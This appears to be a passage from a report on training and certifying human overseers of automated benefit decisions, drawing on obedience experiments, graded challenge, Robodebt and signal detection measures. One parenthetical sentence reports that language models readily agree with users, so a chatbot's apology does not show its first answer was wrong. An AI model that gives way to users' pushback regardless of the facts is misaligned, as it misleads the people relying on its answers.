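The interviews afterwards are more useful for training than the compliance rate. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of the 21 nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Practice at reading labels might have helped the first group, but not the nurses who already knew the dose was over the limit.

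Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. These were different people, mostly students, and no doctor was on the phone, so the comparison doesn't measure how much people overestimate their willingness to refuse. It is still a reason not to end a course by asking officers whether they would override a wrong recommendation.

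In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a similar order under different conditions, and most nurses did not obey.

| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never heard of | Someone using the name of a doctor they knew |
| Drug | Invented for the experiment | Valium, which they knew well |
| Colleagues | Nobody available to ask | Nurses could consult freely |
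| Nurses who went to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

Three things changed between the studies, so nobody can say which mattered most, and both samples were small. But two of the changes suggest steps an organisation can take. Nurses who were familiar with Valium knew what too much of it does, which supports teaching operators the task itself. Nurses who could ask a colleague could check their doubts before confronting a doctor. An officer who works alone on a system she barely understands is in a position closer to that of Hofling's nurses than to that of Rank and Jacobson's.

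More recent simulations fall between the two. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues in which an actor playing a senior physician gave 48 children's resuscitation teams a wrong order for a heart drug, and half the teams followed it. In a 2022 study by Violato and colleagues, 38 of 59 students directly challenged a senior anaesthetist who kept failing to insert a breathing tube. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* acknowledges that the staff running the simulation wondered whether the actors had been too mild, so that figure may overstate how readily students object.

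*Facing hierarchy*, an interview study of trainee obstetricians, describes how trainees experienced staying silent in a simulation where a supervising physician endorsed a wrong decision. One "didn't like it at the moment" but reasoned that the supervisor had the clinical experience. Another did not challenge the supervisor because "she's a staff" and the trainee was still in training. The hierarchy affected them even though they knew that a more senior trainee was playing the supervisor.

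In Stanley Milgram's well-known obedience experiments, an experimenter told people to give a "learner" what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% continued to the maximum voltage. Obedience depended on, among other things, how legitimate and directive the experimenter was, how far away he was, how close the participant was to the learner, and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey. For the benefits agency, this suggests giving the officer a colleague who can back her up, and letting her speak to claimants instead of only reading about them. This is an extrapolation, because a recommendation on a screen differs from an experimenter in the room, though the officer's team leader is a closer match.

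### Graded challenge

Airlines started training crews to object after accidents in which someone in the cockpit had noticed the problem. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain worked on a landing-gear fault. The other two crew members in the cockpit knew fuel was running low and mentioned it, but not forcefully enough to change his plan. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. NASA held a workshop on crew coordination the following year, and United soon introduced one of the first full courses in what became *crew resource management*. These courses teach junior crew members to state concerns clearly, and captains to ask for concerns and respond to them. They also teach crews to divide up work and maintain a shared understanding of the flight.

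The psychologist Eduardo Salas and his colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2001. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators, but the reviewers could not establish whether it had made flying safer. Crashes are so rare that comparing airlines with and without the training would reveal little.

*Graded challenge* means raising a concern in increasingly firm steps. In its simplest form, the *two-challenge rule*, someone who gets no adequate answer to a concern states it again, and acts if the second attempt also fails. Acting can mean taking the controls in a cockpit, while in a hospital it usually means calling someone more senior. In *Simulation-enhanced nurse mentoring to improve preeclampsia and eclampsia care*, nurse mentors in the Indian state of Bihar reported that nurses used the rule with doctors. In their example, the nurse says that the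 doctor's drug won't prevent convulsions and names another that the patient needs for her blood pressure. She gives a reason and an alternative, so the doctor has something specific to answer.

A longer version, PACE, stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency action. *Twelve Tips for running in-situ simulation during a Coronavirus pandemic* recommends it as a way to question a colleague with less risk of conflict. The benefits officer might use it when the system has recommended stopping twenty payments because the claimants missed appointments at the Mill Road office on 3 March, and her team leader wants the batch approved by noon.

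| Step | What the officer says |
|---|---|
| Probe | "All twenty of these rest on appointments at Mill Road on the same day. Do we know the office was open?" |
| Alert | "I've just rung them. A burst pipe closed the office on 3 March, so nobody could have attended. If we approve these, twenty people lose Friday's payment." |
| Challenge | "I'm asking you to take these twenty out of the batch before noon. Is there anything on file that shows they missed a different appointment?" |
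| Emergency action | "I've put the twenty on hold and called the duty manager. My note says what Mill Road told me and what we still need to check." |

The second and third steps are her two challenges. She doesn't need all four steps if the team leader agrees after the first, and she could start at the second if it were already 11.55. She can take the last step only if the agency has given her a hold button and a duty manager who answers the phone.

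Trainers should also run a version of the exercise in which the team leader has a good reply, for example that Mill Road rebooked everyone for 10 March and these twenty missed that appointment too. The officer should check this and, if it is true, withdraw her objection. If the team leader is always wrong, officers will learn to recite the four steps as a procedure whenever they meet resistance.

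The person who hears the objection needs practice too. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* analysed debriefs from simulated patient discharges and concluded that both sides' behaviour affected whether the message got through. It recommends training speakers and receivers equally, and teaching receivers to listen to understand rather than to reply. The team leader should therefore play herself in some exercises, with her own deadline, and practise asking what the officer has seen before she defends the batch.

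(Challenging a chatbot is different. Given how readily language models agree with users, an apology tells the officer nothing about whether the first answer was wrong.)

### Does rehearsal change behaviour?

The most encouraging study of the two-challenge rule comes from May Pian-Smith and her colleagues in Boston. They put trainee anaesthetists through a simulated operation in which they could challenge a surgeon, another anaesthetist and a nurse. They then taught the trainees the rule in a debrief and ran a second operation. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) report in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* that the trainees got better at speaking up, but Pian-Smith's team had expected much higher scores because they had told the trainees they would have chances to practise speaking up.

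*Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) reports a stricter test, a randomised trial of a workshop on speaking up. The participants were anaesthetists who had finished their training, and the trial ran between 2008 and 2011 during a crisis-management course they had to attend. The workshop made no statistically significant difference to what they did in the simulator. Only 25% of participants spoke up to a fellow anaesthetist.

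The two studies are compatible. Pian-Smith's trainees may have improved because they had just learned what the exercise was about, and no untrained group did the second operation for comparison. Raemer's participants also had years of habit to overcome. The practical difference for an agency is large, though, because an officer who objects five minutes after a lesson on objecting may not do so during ordinary work.

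Other results depend heavily on what the researchers measured. O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 programmes in healthcare, including these two. Thomas and colleagues found that teams trained in teamwork asked more questions, shared more information and asserted themselves more in a simulated resuscitation than a control group. O'Connor and colleagues showed new doctors videos of senior physicians recalling times when they had struggled to speak up, but this did not significantly improve how the new doctors spoke up in exercises with actors. In another programme, 78% of participants said afterwards that they were better able to question people in authority, but this was a self-report, like the answers from Hofling's second group.

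*Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* summarises a Swiss trial that compared simulation with video training for 85 operating-room staff. Neither method significantly improved *psychological safety*, the shared belief that people can take a risk such as speaking up without suffering for it, though the simulation group reported being more willing to speak up. They may have learned what to say without coming to believe that it was any safer to say it in their own department.

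Leaders seem to affect that belief. Sayre and colleagues showed nurses videos of their hospital's senior staff saying that they expected and supported speaking up, then had the nurses write action plans. The nurses' survey scores rose, while a control group's did not. Another study in the review found that teams felt less safe when the person leading a debrief judged them negatively. O'Donovan and McAuliffe doubt that education alone can change such deep-rooted behaviour, and recommend visible support from leaders, longer programmes and more objective measures.

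Even the value of speaking up is hard to isolate. ECRI's *Speak-Up Techniques Result in Improved Outcomes in Simulated Anesthesia Induction* (2012) summarises a study of 31 anaesthesia teams, which found that teams that spoke up more also performed better technically. Speaking up may have helped them, or more skilled people may find it easier to speak up.

### What a course cannot supply

The EU's AI Act will require deployers to give overseers authority and support as well as training. In practice, to use that authority, an overseer needs enough time, a way to stop things, protection when she is wrong, and targets that don't penalise her for disagreeing.

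Time is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose an officer works seven hours a day on files and one file in ten needs 25 minutes, because she has to read the post and telephone someone. With a target of 60 files, the six hard ones take 150 minutes and leave her five minutes for each of the others. With a target of 100, the ten hard ones take 250 minutes, and each of the other 90 gets less than two minutes. She will probably meet the second target by treating hard files as easy ones, even before her attention flags late in the shift.

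Nurses in *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* said they normally double-checked doctors' orders, often in pairs, but sometimes skipped the check and followed routine when the ward was busy. A manager who sets officers a daily target is therefore also deciding how many files they will check.

The officer needs to be able to hold one payment decision until someone resolves her doubt. For a fault like the one at Mill Road, she also needs to be able to pause every recommendation of that kind, because her colleagues may be approving the same error. A co-pilot already has her own set of controls, and the two-challenge rule gives her permission to use them. The agency has to build equivalent controls for its officers. It could let any officer pause one type of recommendation for a working day, after which a manager outside her team would decide whether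 to continue the pause.

Some hierarchy is still necessary. *What Is Teamwork?* reports that members of a newborn resuscitation team saw it as a positive part of how they worked, although differences in rank and experience could also make it harder to speak up. The agency also needs somebody to make the final decision, and a short pause lets the officer prevent harm without giving her that role.

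An officer most needs protection when she turns out to be wrong, which will happen often even if she is good at her job. The officer in the earlier example, who telephoned every claimant, corrected 49 errors but created 19. If her manager investigates each of the 19, she will hear about her mistakes every few weeks and almost never about the 49 people she helped. Accepting all of the system's outputs would leave 50 errors in place, but they would count as the system's errors rather than hers.

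The agency can state in writing that it will judge an override by what the officer knew and checked, and will investigate wrongly accepted recommendations in the same way. It should also avoid setting a normal rate of disagreement, or a minimum rate, which would be just as bad. If managers question anyone who overrides more than 5% of recommendations, officers will limit their overrides and make too few in any week when the system goes wrong.

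Officers who fear the consequences of objecting may use a slower, safer channel, such as a formal report. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* cites a review which found that nurses in East Asian hospitals with strong hierarchies preferred formal reports to speaking directly. Reports are useful for finding patterns, but they are too slow to stop a payment decision that takes effect the same day.

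### Accountability, and what for

Holding operators accountable can reduce automation bias, though it might seem to conflict with protecting them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again using students, a simulated flight task and an imperfect automated aid. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students accountable for nothing. Accountability for response speed or for the tracking task did not reduce these errors.

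It matters what people are held accountable for. An agency that reviews officers on how many files they close per day is holding them accountable for speed when it should be holding them accountable for judgement.

The result may not carry over fully to experienced staff. In the 1998 simulator study of professional pilots, Mosier and her colleagues also told some of the pilots that they were accountable, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Similarly, JoVE, an educational publisher, cites a 1995 study in which nurses who had defied an inappropriate order felt more personal responsibility than nurses who had obeyed one. If feeling accountable does make professionals check more, telling them that they are accountable may not be enough to make them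 feel it.

Fear can also make accountability counterproductive. The nurses who described dropping their double checks worried about legal action and their standing at work. This made them diligent, but they also kept records partly as a legal defence and tended to conceal their mistakes. An agency whose officers behaved this way would have tidy records but know little about how often its system misled them. It would do better to ask officers to explain a sample of their decisions, including both acceptances and overrides, to a colleague who can help them but cannot discipline them.

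### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not use AI, shows what can happen when staff do object and the organisation doesn't want to listen. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with tax office figures for their annual income, and used the difference to claim back benefits. Where it lacked detailed records, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

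Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13. Averaging her annual income of $26,000 over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. She earned nothing in those fortnights, and the law based her entitlement on what she actually earned in each one.

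Before Robodebt, compliance officers commonly asked an employer for the missing details. The scheme largely removed that step and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Experienced officers could see what was wrong, and some said so.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, heard from Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had noticed that the scheme was producing wrong debts and understood why. In early 2017 she wrote to the head of her department with detailed warnings. The scheme ran for more than two years after that, and she had left the department by the time she testified. Lawyers in another department had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that its method of calculating debts might not be consistent with the law.

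Formal authority did not stop it either. Terry Carney, a long-serving member of the tribunal that heard appeals against welfare decisions, ruled in 2017 that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so his rulings stayed unpublished and applied only to the people in those cases. Later that year, it did not renew his appointment. Nobody has shown that his rulings were the reason, but other tribunal members would have noticed that he was not reappointed after making them.

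The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, as it conceded a court case, and later agreed to repay the money. The Royal Commission found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

Taylor needed someone with the power to suspend the scheme, no stake in its savings and a duty to answer her, and better training would not have given her that. An agency could require someone outside the team that runs the system to reply in writing to every objection about the system itself, and could publish how many objections led to a change. Otherwise its officers may conclude that speaking up won't change anything, which would have been a reasonable belief after Robodebt. *Development and Evaluation of a “Speak-Up” Program for Patient Safety* lists the same belief among the reasons nurses stay silent, along with fear of retaliation.

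### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a more general case against relying on operators. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that because the policies assume people can, governments can adopt flawed or controversial systems by promising that a person will check the results. This reassures the public without fixing the systems' problems, and it lets agencies and vendors pass responsibility to the operator.

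Green would make agencies justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that any proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives should be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that an operator with limited control over an automated system can end up absorbing the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, but the operator's blame protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only the signal sent to the valve. Many people still blamed the accident on operator error.

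The Patriot tactical director's case is similar, since an Army board recommended a reprimand for him although he had done much as he was trained to do. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a more extreme case at the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system, again not AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Those in charge were readier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was faulty. The paper quotes a researcher who called it "a scandal about the gross failure of management".

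Training can make this worse. If the benefits agency has a certificate showing that the officer completed a course on automation bias, it has a stronger case for blaming her when a wrongful stop gets through, even if she had only two minutes to review the file.

Both critics describe nominal review, in which the operator has a button and little else. An officer who has practised on the system's real failures, has time to telephone people, and can hold a decision without risking her job does a different job from that operator. Her authority also answers part of Elish's objection, because it is fairer to hold someone responsible for what she could have prevented. If intervening takes both understanding and control, as Gaube and colleagues argue, failures by people who lacked one are weak evidence about people who have both.

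The reply is plausible, but weaker than it sounds. Professional pilots have extensive training, full authority over the aircraft and strong reasons to care about the outcome, and they still showed automation bias in the simulator. An organisation can also say after any failure that the operators would have succeeded with a little more training or authority, so the claim needs a test that it could fail.

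One test of these measures would randomly assign many benefits offices to four groups. Officers in the first group would get the usual briefing and targets. The second group would also practise on system failures and rehearse objecting. The third would get the usual briefing and targets plus extra time, a hold button and written protection, and the fourth would get all of these. A further group of files would go through with no individual review, and the money saved would pay for testing and correcting the system. Researchers would recheck a sample of files from every group, count the wrongful stops and wrong overrides, and measure the harm each caused.

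If the reply is right, the fourth group should do clearly better than the other groups and better than the system without review. If it does about as well as the first group, Green is right about what people can do, at least for this job. If training alone works as well as the full package, authority matters less than this section has suggested. The trial would have to last long enough for officers to find out whether the promised protection was real, probably a year or more.

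Even a good result would not settle Green's second point, because officers could correct every wrong debt that reached them while the promise of human review still helped a minister defend an unlawful scheme. To test that, researchers could give officials a proposal for a flawed system, with and without a promise of human review, and see whether the promise made them more likely to approve it. Researchers could also check agencies' records for how many systems the agencies changed or withdrew because operators objected, and whom they disciplined when a system failed.

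## Testing judgement before an operator is certified

Before an agency gives an officer a hold button and protection for honest mistakes, it should find out whether she can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. Most records that organisations keep about their operators don't show this.

### What the usual records leave out

Course completion is the easiest thing to record. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes how an auditor might use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer "has received adequate training". The alternative is to test whether overseers catch a system's errors while monitoring it for a set period. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can tick every item even if its overseers would catch no errors. Testing takes money and expertise, and results from one setting may not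 hold in another. EDPS (2025), guidance from the data protection supervisor for the EU's institutions, defines effective oversight by its "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which attendance records do not measure.

Some organisations ask operators how much they trust the system. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, while someone who distrusts it may have to rely on it anyway. Stated trust and behaviour can also change independently, as they did in one of the Berlin experiments.

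The override rate can't distinguish careful review from random rejection, although it looks more objective because it counts what people do. Suppose the benefits agency tests officers on 200 closed files, and the AI's recommendation is wrong in 40 of them. One officer reads carefully and rejects 48 recommendations, including 32 of the wrong ones. Another rejects 48 at random and catches about ten of the wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 24%.

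### Discrimination and readiness to accept

*Signal detection theory* separately measures how well a person can distinguish two kinds of case and how much evidence she wants before she acts. Psychologists have used it since the 1950s to study hearing, memory, medical diagnosis and jury decisions. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it for people who look for errors in AI output.

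In this theory, each recommendation leaves the officer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong recommendations make her more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong ones look fine and some right ones look odd. She rejects a recommendation when her suspicion passes a threshold. The test gives two rates:

- H is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects.
- F is the share of right outputs that she rejects.

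The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Two measures follow:

- d' = z(H) − z(F) measures discrimination, the distance between the two groups in the officer's mind. A d' of 0 means that she can't tell them apart.
- c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)] measures her readiness to accept. A positive c means that she leans towards accepting, and a negative c that she leans towards rejecting.

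Suppose three officers take the 200-file test. Ana rejects 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, her d' is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and her c is −0.5 × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22.

| Officer | Wrong outputs rejected, of 40 | Right outputs rejected, of 160 | Decisions correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 32 | 16 | 88% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Ben | 36 | 64 | 66% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
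| Cleo | 8 | 2 | 83% | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| Anyone who accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | | |

Cleo misses 32 of the 40 errors, yet her accuracy is only five points below Ana's, and she would pass a test that required 80%. Her score is high because most of the outputs are right, so anyone who accepts nearly all of them will do well.

Ben is slightly better than Cleo at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but his accuracy is much worse because he rejects too readily. A lecture on automation bias could make him worse. It would make sense for Cleo, but it would not be enough. If she kept her d' of 1.40 and moved to a neutral threshold (c = 0), she would catch about 76% of the errors but also reject about 24% of the right outputs. To improve both figures, she has to learn more about the task or about where the system fails.

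Trainers can waste a lot of effort if they confuse a change in an operator's threshold with a decline in the operator's ability to tell good cases from bad ones. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty has changed, and existing remedies for that would fail if the inspectors were getting worse at telling good items from faulty ones.

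The threshold also depends on what the screen shows. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI but got no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, while those who only explored the evidence kept about the same threshold as people working alone. People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on the threshold. An agency should therefore test officers, including experienced ones, on the same screens they will use at work.

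The test also has to mix right outputs with wrong ones. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, explains why with the example of a memory test that contains only faces the person has seen before. Someone who says "yes" to every face gets 100%, even if she remembers none of them. An exercise in which every recommendation is wrong has the same flaw, because an operator who rejects everything would get full marks.

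The formulas fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual correction counts half a case instead of none, but it can mislead when the two groups differ in size. It can give someone who accepts all 200 outputs a d' of about 0.5, even though she has not distinguished between the groups. Examiners should therefore look at the counts as well.

The theory also assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs. If the widths differ, d' changes when the threshold does. Stanislaw and Todorov consider this assumption particularly doubtful, and the agency can't test it with accept-or-reject answers. It can avoid the problem by having officers rate how likely each output is to be wrong, say from 1 to 6. It can then calculate how often an officer would rate the wrong output higher if she saw one wrong and one right output together, which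 would be 50% of the time if she were guessing.

### How far a result can travel

Ana caught 32 of the 40 errors, or 80%, but on another 40 she might have caught 28 or 35. The 95% interval for her catch rate runs from about 65% to 90%, so the agency can say that she is much better than Cleo but has only a rough estimate of her own rate. With 160 errors in the test, the interval would be about half as wide.

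Chance matters more when people can retake the test. An officer who catches 70% of errors on average has about an 11% chance of catching 32 or more out of 40. Over three attempts, her chance of doing so at least once rises to about 30%. Using new files each time and combining the results is better than keeping the best score.

An overall rate can also hide a weakness with one type of error. The Berlin students who had practised on missed faults still followed a wrong diagnosis, so the agency should score wrong recommendations and missing alerts separately. But if it splits 40 errors into four classes of ten, a score of eight out of ten has a confidence interval of about 49% to 94%, so testing each class properly takes several days of files.

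A fifth of the outputs in this test are wrong, because a test with a realistic share would contain too few errors to measure anything. That creates a different problem. Suppose Ana moves to work where only 1% of outputs are wrong, and she keeps the same rates. Out of 10,000 outputs:

- 100 are wrong, and she rejects 80 of them.
- 9,900 are right, and she rejects 990 of them.

The operator makes 1,070 rejections, of which 80, or about 7%, are correct, compared with 67% in the test. Her sensitivity (d') and response bias (c) have not changed, but a manager who looked only at her overrides would conclude that she had lost her judgement. In practice, her hit and false-alarm rates would probably change too, because people search differently when errors are rare.

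### Measures of appropriate reliance

The simplest measures used by researchers who study how people use AI advice are the same rates under other names. *Over-reliance* is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts (1 − H), and *under-reliance* is the share of right outputs that they reject (F). Ana's over-reliance is 20% and her under-reliance is 10%. Ben would score better than Ana if only over-reliance were measured. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance but only 8 measured under-reliance.

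These rates show that Ana missed eight errors but not why. To find out, the agency can have her record her own decision before she sees the AI's. *Relative self-reliance* is then the share of cases in which she was right, the AI was wrong and she kept her answer. *Relative AI reliance* is the share in which she was wrong, the AI was right and she switched. Suppose her 200 files looked like this:

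| AI's output | Ana's first decision | Files | What she did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 34 | Kept her decision on 32, gave way on 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Accepted the output on all 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | Switched on 24, kept her decision on 16 |
| Right | Right | 120 | Accepted the output on all 120 |

Her relative self-reliance is 32 out of 34, or 94%, and her relative AI reliance is 24 out of 40, or 60%. She missed eight of the AI's errors, but she changed a correct answer to match the AI's on only two of those files. On the other six she had already made the same mistake herself, so she needs more teaching on claims of that kind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

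People are often worse at accepting an AI's correct answer than at rejecting a wrong one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, people wrongly ignored it in about 14% of all cases and wrongly gave way in fewer than 3%. A certification test that measured only resistance to bad advice would have missed the more common mistake of rejecting good advice.

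Some medical researchers count only the cases in which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports a rate of about 7%, and other medical studies have found 6% to 11%. Such figures are comparable only if they are shares of the same total. Ana's two reversals are 1% of all her files, 5% of the wrong outputs, and 6% of the wrong outputs on files she had first decided correctly.

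When the answer is a number, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the gap between their first estimate and the advice. An officer who estimates a claimant's monthly earnings at £400, sees the system's estimate of £600 and settles on £500 has a weight of 0.5. This measures how much the system influenced her, but not whether she was right to change her estimate.

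Measures that need a first decision may overstate how well an officer will do at work, where the recommendation is already on the screen, because asking people to decide first is itself a technique for reducing over-reliance. The agency could use the normal screen for the part of the test that counts towards the certificate, and the decide-first format to find out what each officer still needs to learn.

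### Setting a pass standard

No value of d' or c is good enough in every setting, because the best threshold depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to calculate that threshold from the error rate, the person's d' and the relative harms and benefits of the possible outcomes.

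People don't reliably find that threshold on their own. In Madhavan and Gonzalez's *Effects of Sensitivity, Criterion Shifts, and Subjective Confidence*, 24 students each searched 800 X-ray images of luggage for weapons. Since 40% of the bags contained one, the best policy was to stop a bag if its image was at least 1.5 times as likely to come from a bag with a weapon as from one without. Most students waited for stronger evidence, even though they got feedback after every bag.

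An agency can set its standard in the following steps.

1. Describe what each mistake does, and to whom. A missed error stops a payment that someone needs, while a wrong rejection delays a correct decision and may create a debt. Claimants' representatives should help to decide how much worse the first is, because that is a value judgement. Say the agency settles on ten times as bad.
2. Estimate how often the system is wrong in real work, by rechecking a sample of files.
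3. Calculate what each candidate's mistakes would cost per 1,000 files. If p is the share of wrong outputs, the cost is 1,000 × [p × (1 − H) × 10 + (1 − p) × F × 1]. Compare this with the cost of accepting everything.
4. Repeat the calculation with other cost ratios. If a candidate passes at one reasonable ratio and fails at another, the agency has to settle the disagreement about costs first.
5. Set separate limits for mistakes that an average should not hide. An officer who overlooks a letter about suicide shouldn't pass because she was quick to spot late wage records.
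6. Allow for chance. If the job requires a catch rate of 75%, 32 out of 40 is not enough to show that Ana meets it, so she should review more files.
7. Try the test on people who have decided claims well by hand, and on people with no training. If the first group fails or the second passes, the test needs repair.

Here are the results of the third step for the three officers, at two different error rates:

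| Officer | Cost when 5% of outputs are wrong | Cost when 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 195 | 119 |
| Ben | 430 | 406 |
| Cleo | 412 | 92 |
| Nobody (accept everything) | 500 | 100 |

At an error rate of 5%, Ana is clearly worth having. At 1%, her mistakes cost more than those of an unreviewed system, and Cleo's cost slightly less, even though Cleo is the worst of the three at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Ana could fix this by requiring more evidence before she rejects an output. With the same d' and a c of about 1.08, she would catch about half of the errors, reject fewer than 2% of the right outputs and bring the cost down to about 67. So the agency should tell officers the error rate and the costs, and certify them for a particular kind of work.

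The fourth step matters most for Ben. With 5% of outputs wrong, he does more harm than good if a missed error is only five times as bad as a wrong rejection (405 against 250 with no reviewer). If it is twenty times as bad, he does much better than no reviewer (480 against 1,000) and better than Cleo. These figures exclude the officers' pay, so a candidate should beat the bottom row by enough to justify the cost of employing her.

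If few trainees can pass, the agency may need to change the process rather than lower the standard. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree. In their reanalysis, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The arrangement did worse than a single advised person when the AI was wrong, so it suits work where the two kinds of mistake are about equally serious.

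### Tests for cases without one right answer

All these calculations require knowing which outputs were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that over-reliance is harder to detect where there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer. Unfairness is a borderline case because, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue, examiners can test whether people detect it, but only after choosing a standard of fairness.

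Medical schools have a test for uncertain cases called the *script concordance test*, which Bernard Charlin and his colleagues in Montreal developed around 2000. The candidate reads a short case and a possible conclusion, then gets a new fact and says whether it makes the conclusion more or less likely, usually on a five-point scale. A panel of perhaps 10 to 20 experts has already answered the same questions. The panel's most common answer earns full marks, and any other answer earns credit in proportion to the number of experts who chose it.

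For example, the officer might be considering whether Rosa and Peter live as a couple when she learns that Peter pays his £60 rent by standing order. Suppose six of ten experts say this makes it less likely that they are a couple, three say it changes nothing, and one says it makes it more likely, because people who wanted to hide a relationship might set up such a payment. An answer of "less likely" then scores 1, "no change" scores 3/6 = 0.5, and "more likely" scores 1/6 = 0.17.

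This test rewards people for adjusting their view sensibly, and it is quick to mark. But in 2013 Matthew Lineberry and his colleagues raised serious objections to it. The scoring can credit contradictory answers, as it does here. Candidates can raise their marks by avoiding the ends of the scale, whatever they think of the case. And studies that called the test reliable had mostly ignored how much the marks would change with a different panel. As with ShadowBox, candidates may also learn to guess what the panel thinks. A candidate who has spotted something that all ten experts missed gets no marks. The agency could use such questions to start a discussion, and require written reasons, but it should not refuse anyone a certificate on the score alone.

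A *situational judgement test* describes a problem at work and asks the candidate to rank or rate several responses. Employers use these tests widely, and medical schools use them to select students. One question might describe the batch from the Mill Road office, with the team leader asking for approval by noon, and offer five responses that range from approving it to telephoning the duty manager. Across pooled studies, scores on such tests correlated with job performance at roughly 0.2 to 0.3. A correlation of that size is useful for comparing a large group of applicants but of little use for judging any one of them.

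The main weakness of using a situational judgement test to certify operators is that candidates can know the best answer and still not act on it. They also have an obvious reason to choose the answer the employer wants. The test can show that a candidate doesn't know when to escalate, but a good score can't show that she will escalate.

An observed simulation is closer to the actual work. The officer handles a full queue while a trained actor plays the team leader, and two assessors independently record what she checks, says and decides. They then ask for her reasons before telling her the outcome. In some cases, the recommendation or the team leader should be right.

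Medical educators have found that performance on one case is a poor guide to performance on the next, so ten short cases are a better test than one long one. Using that many cases makes simulation expensive. Assessors can also disagree about what makes a good answer as much as experts do, so the agency should decide in advance what counts as a serious failure, such as stopping a payment without reading a document on file. Other disagreements can be discussed in the debrief.

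### Granting independence by stages

A certificate implies that an officer is either ready or not. Medical education increasingly uses *entrustment decisions* instead, an approach the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate set out in 2005. Supervisors decide how much supervision a trainee still needs for a particular task. A junior doctor may be ready to admit patients alone at night but still need a senior doctor in the room when she inserts a chest drain.

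| Stage | In a hospital | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
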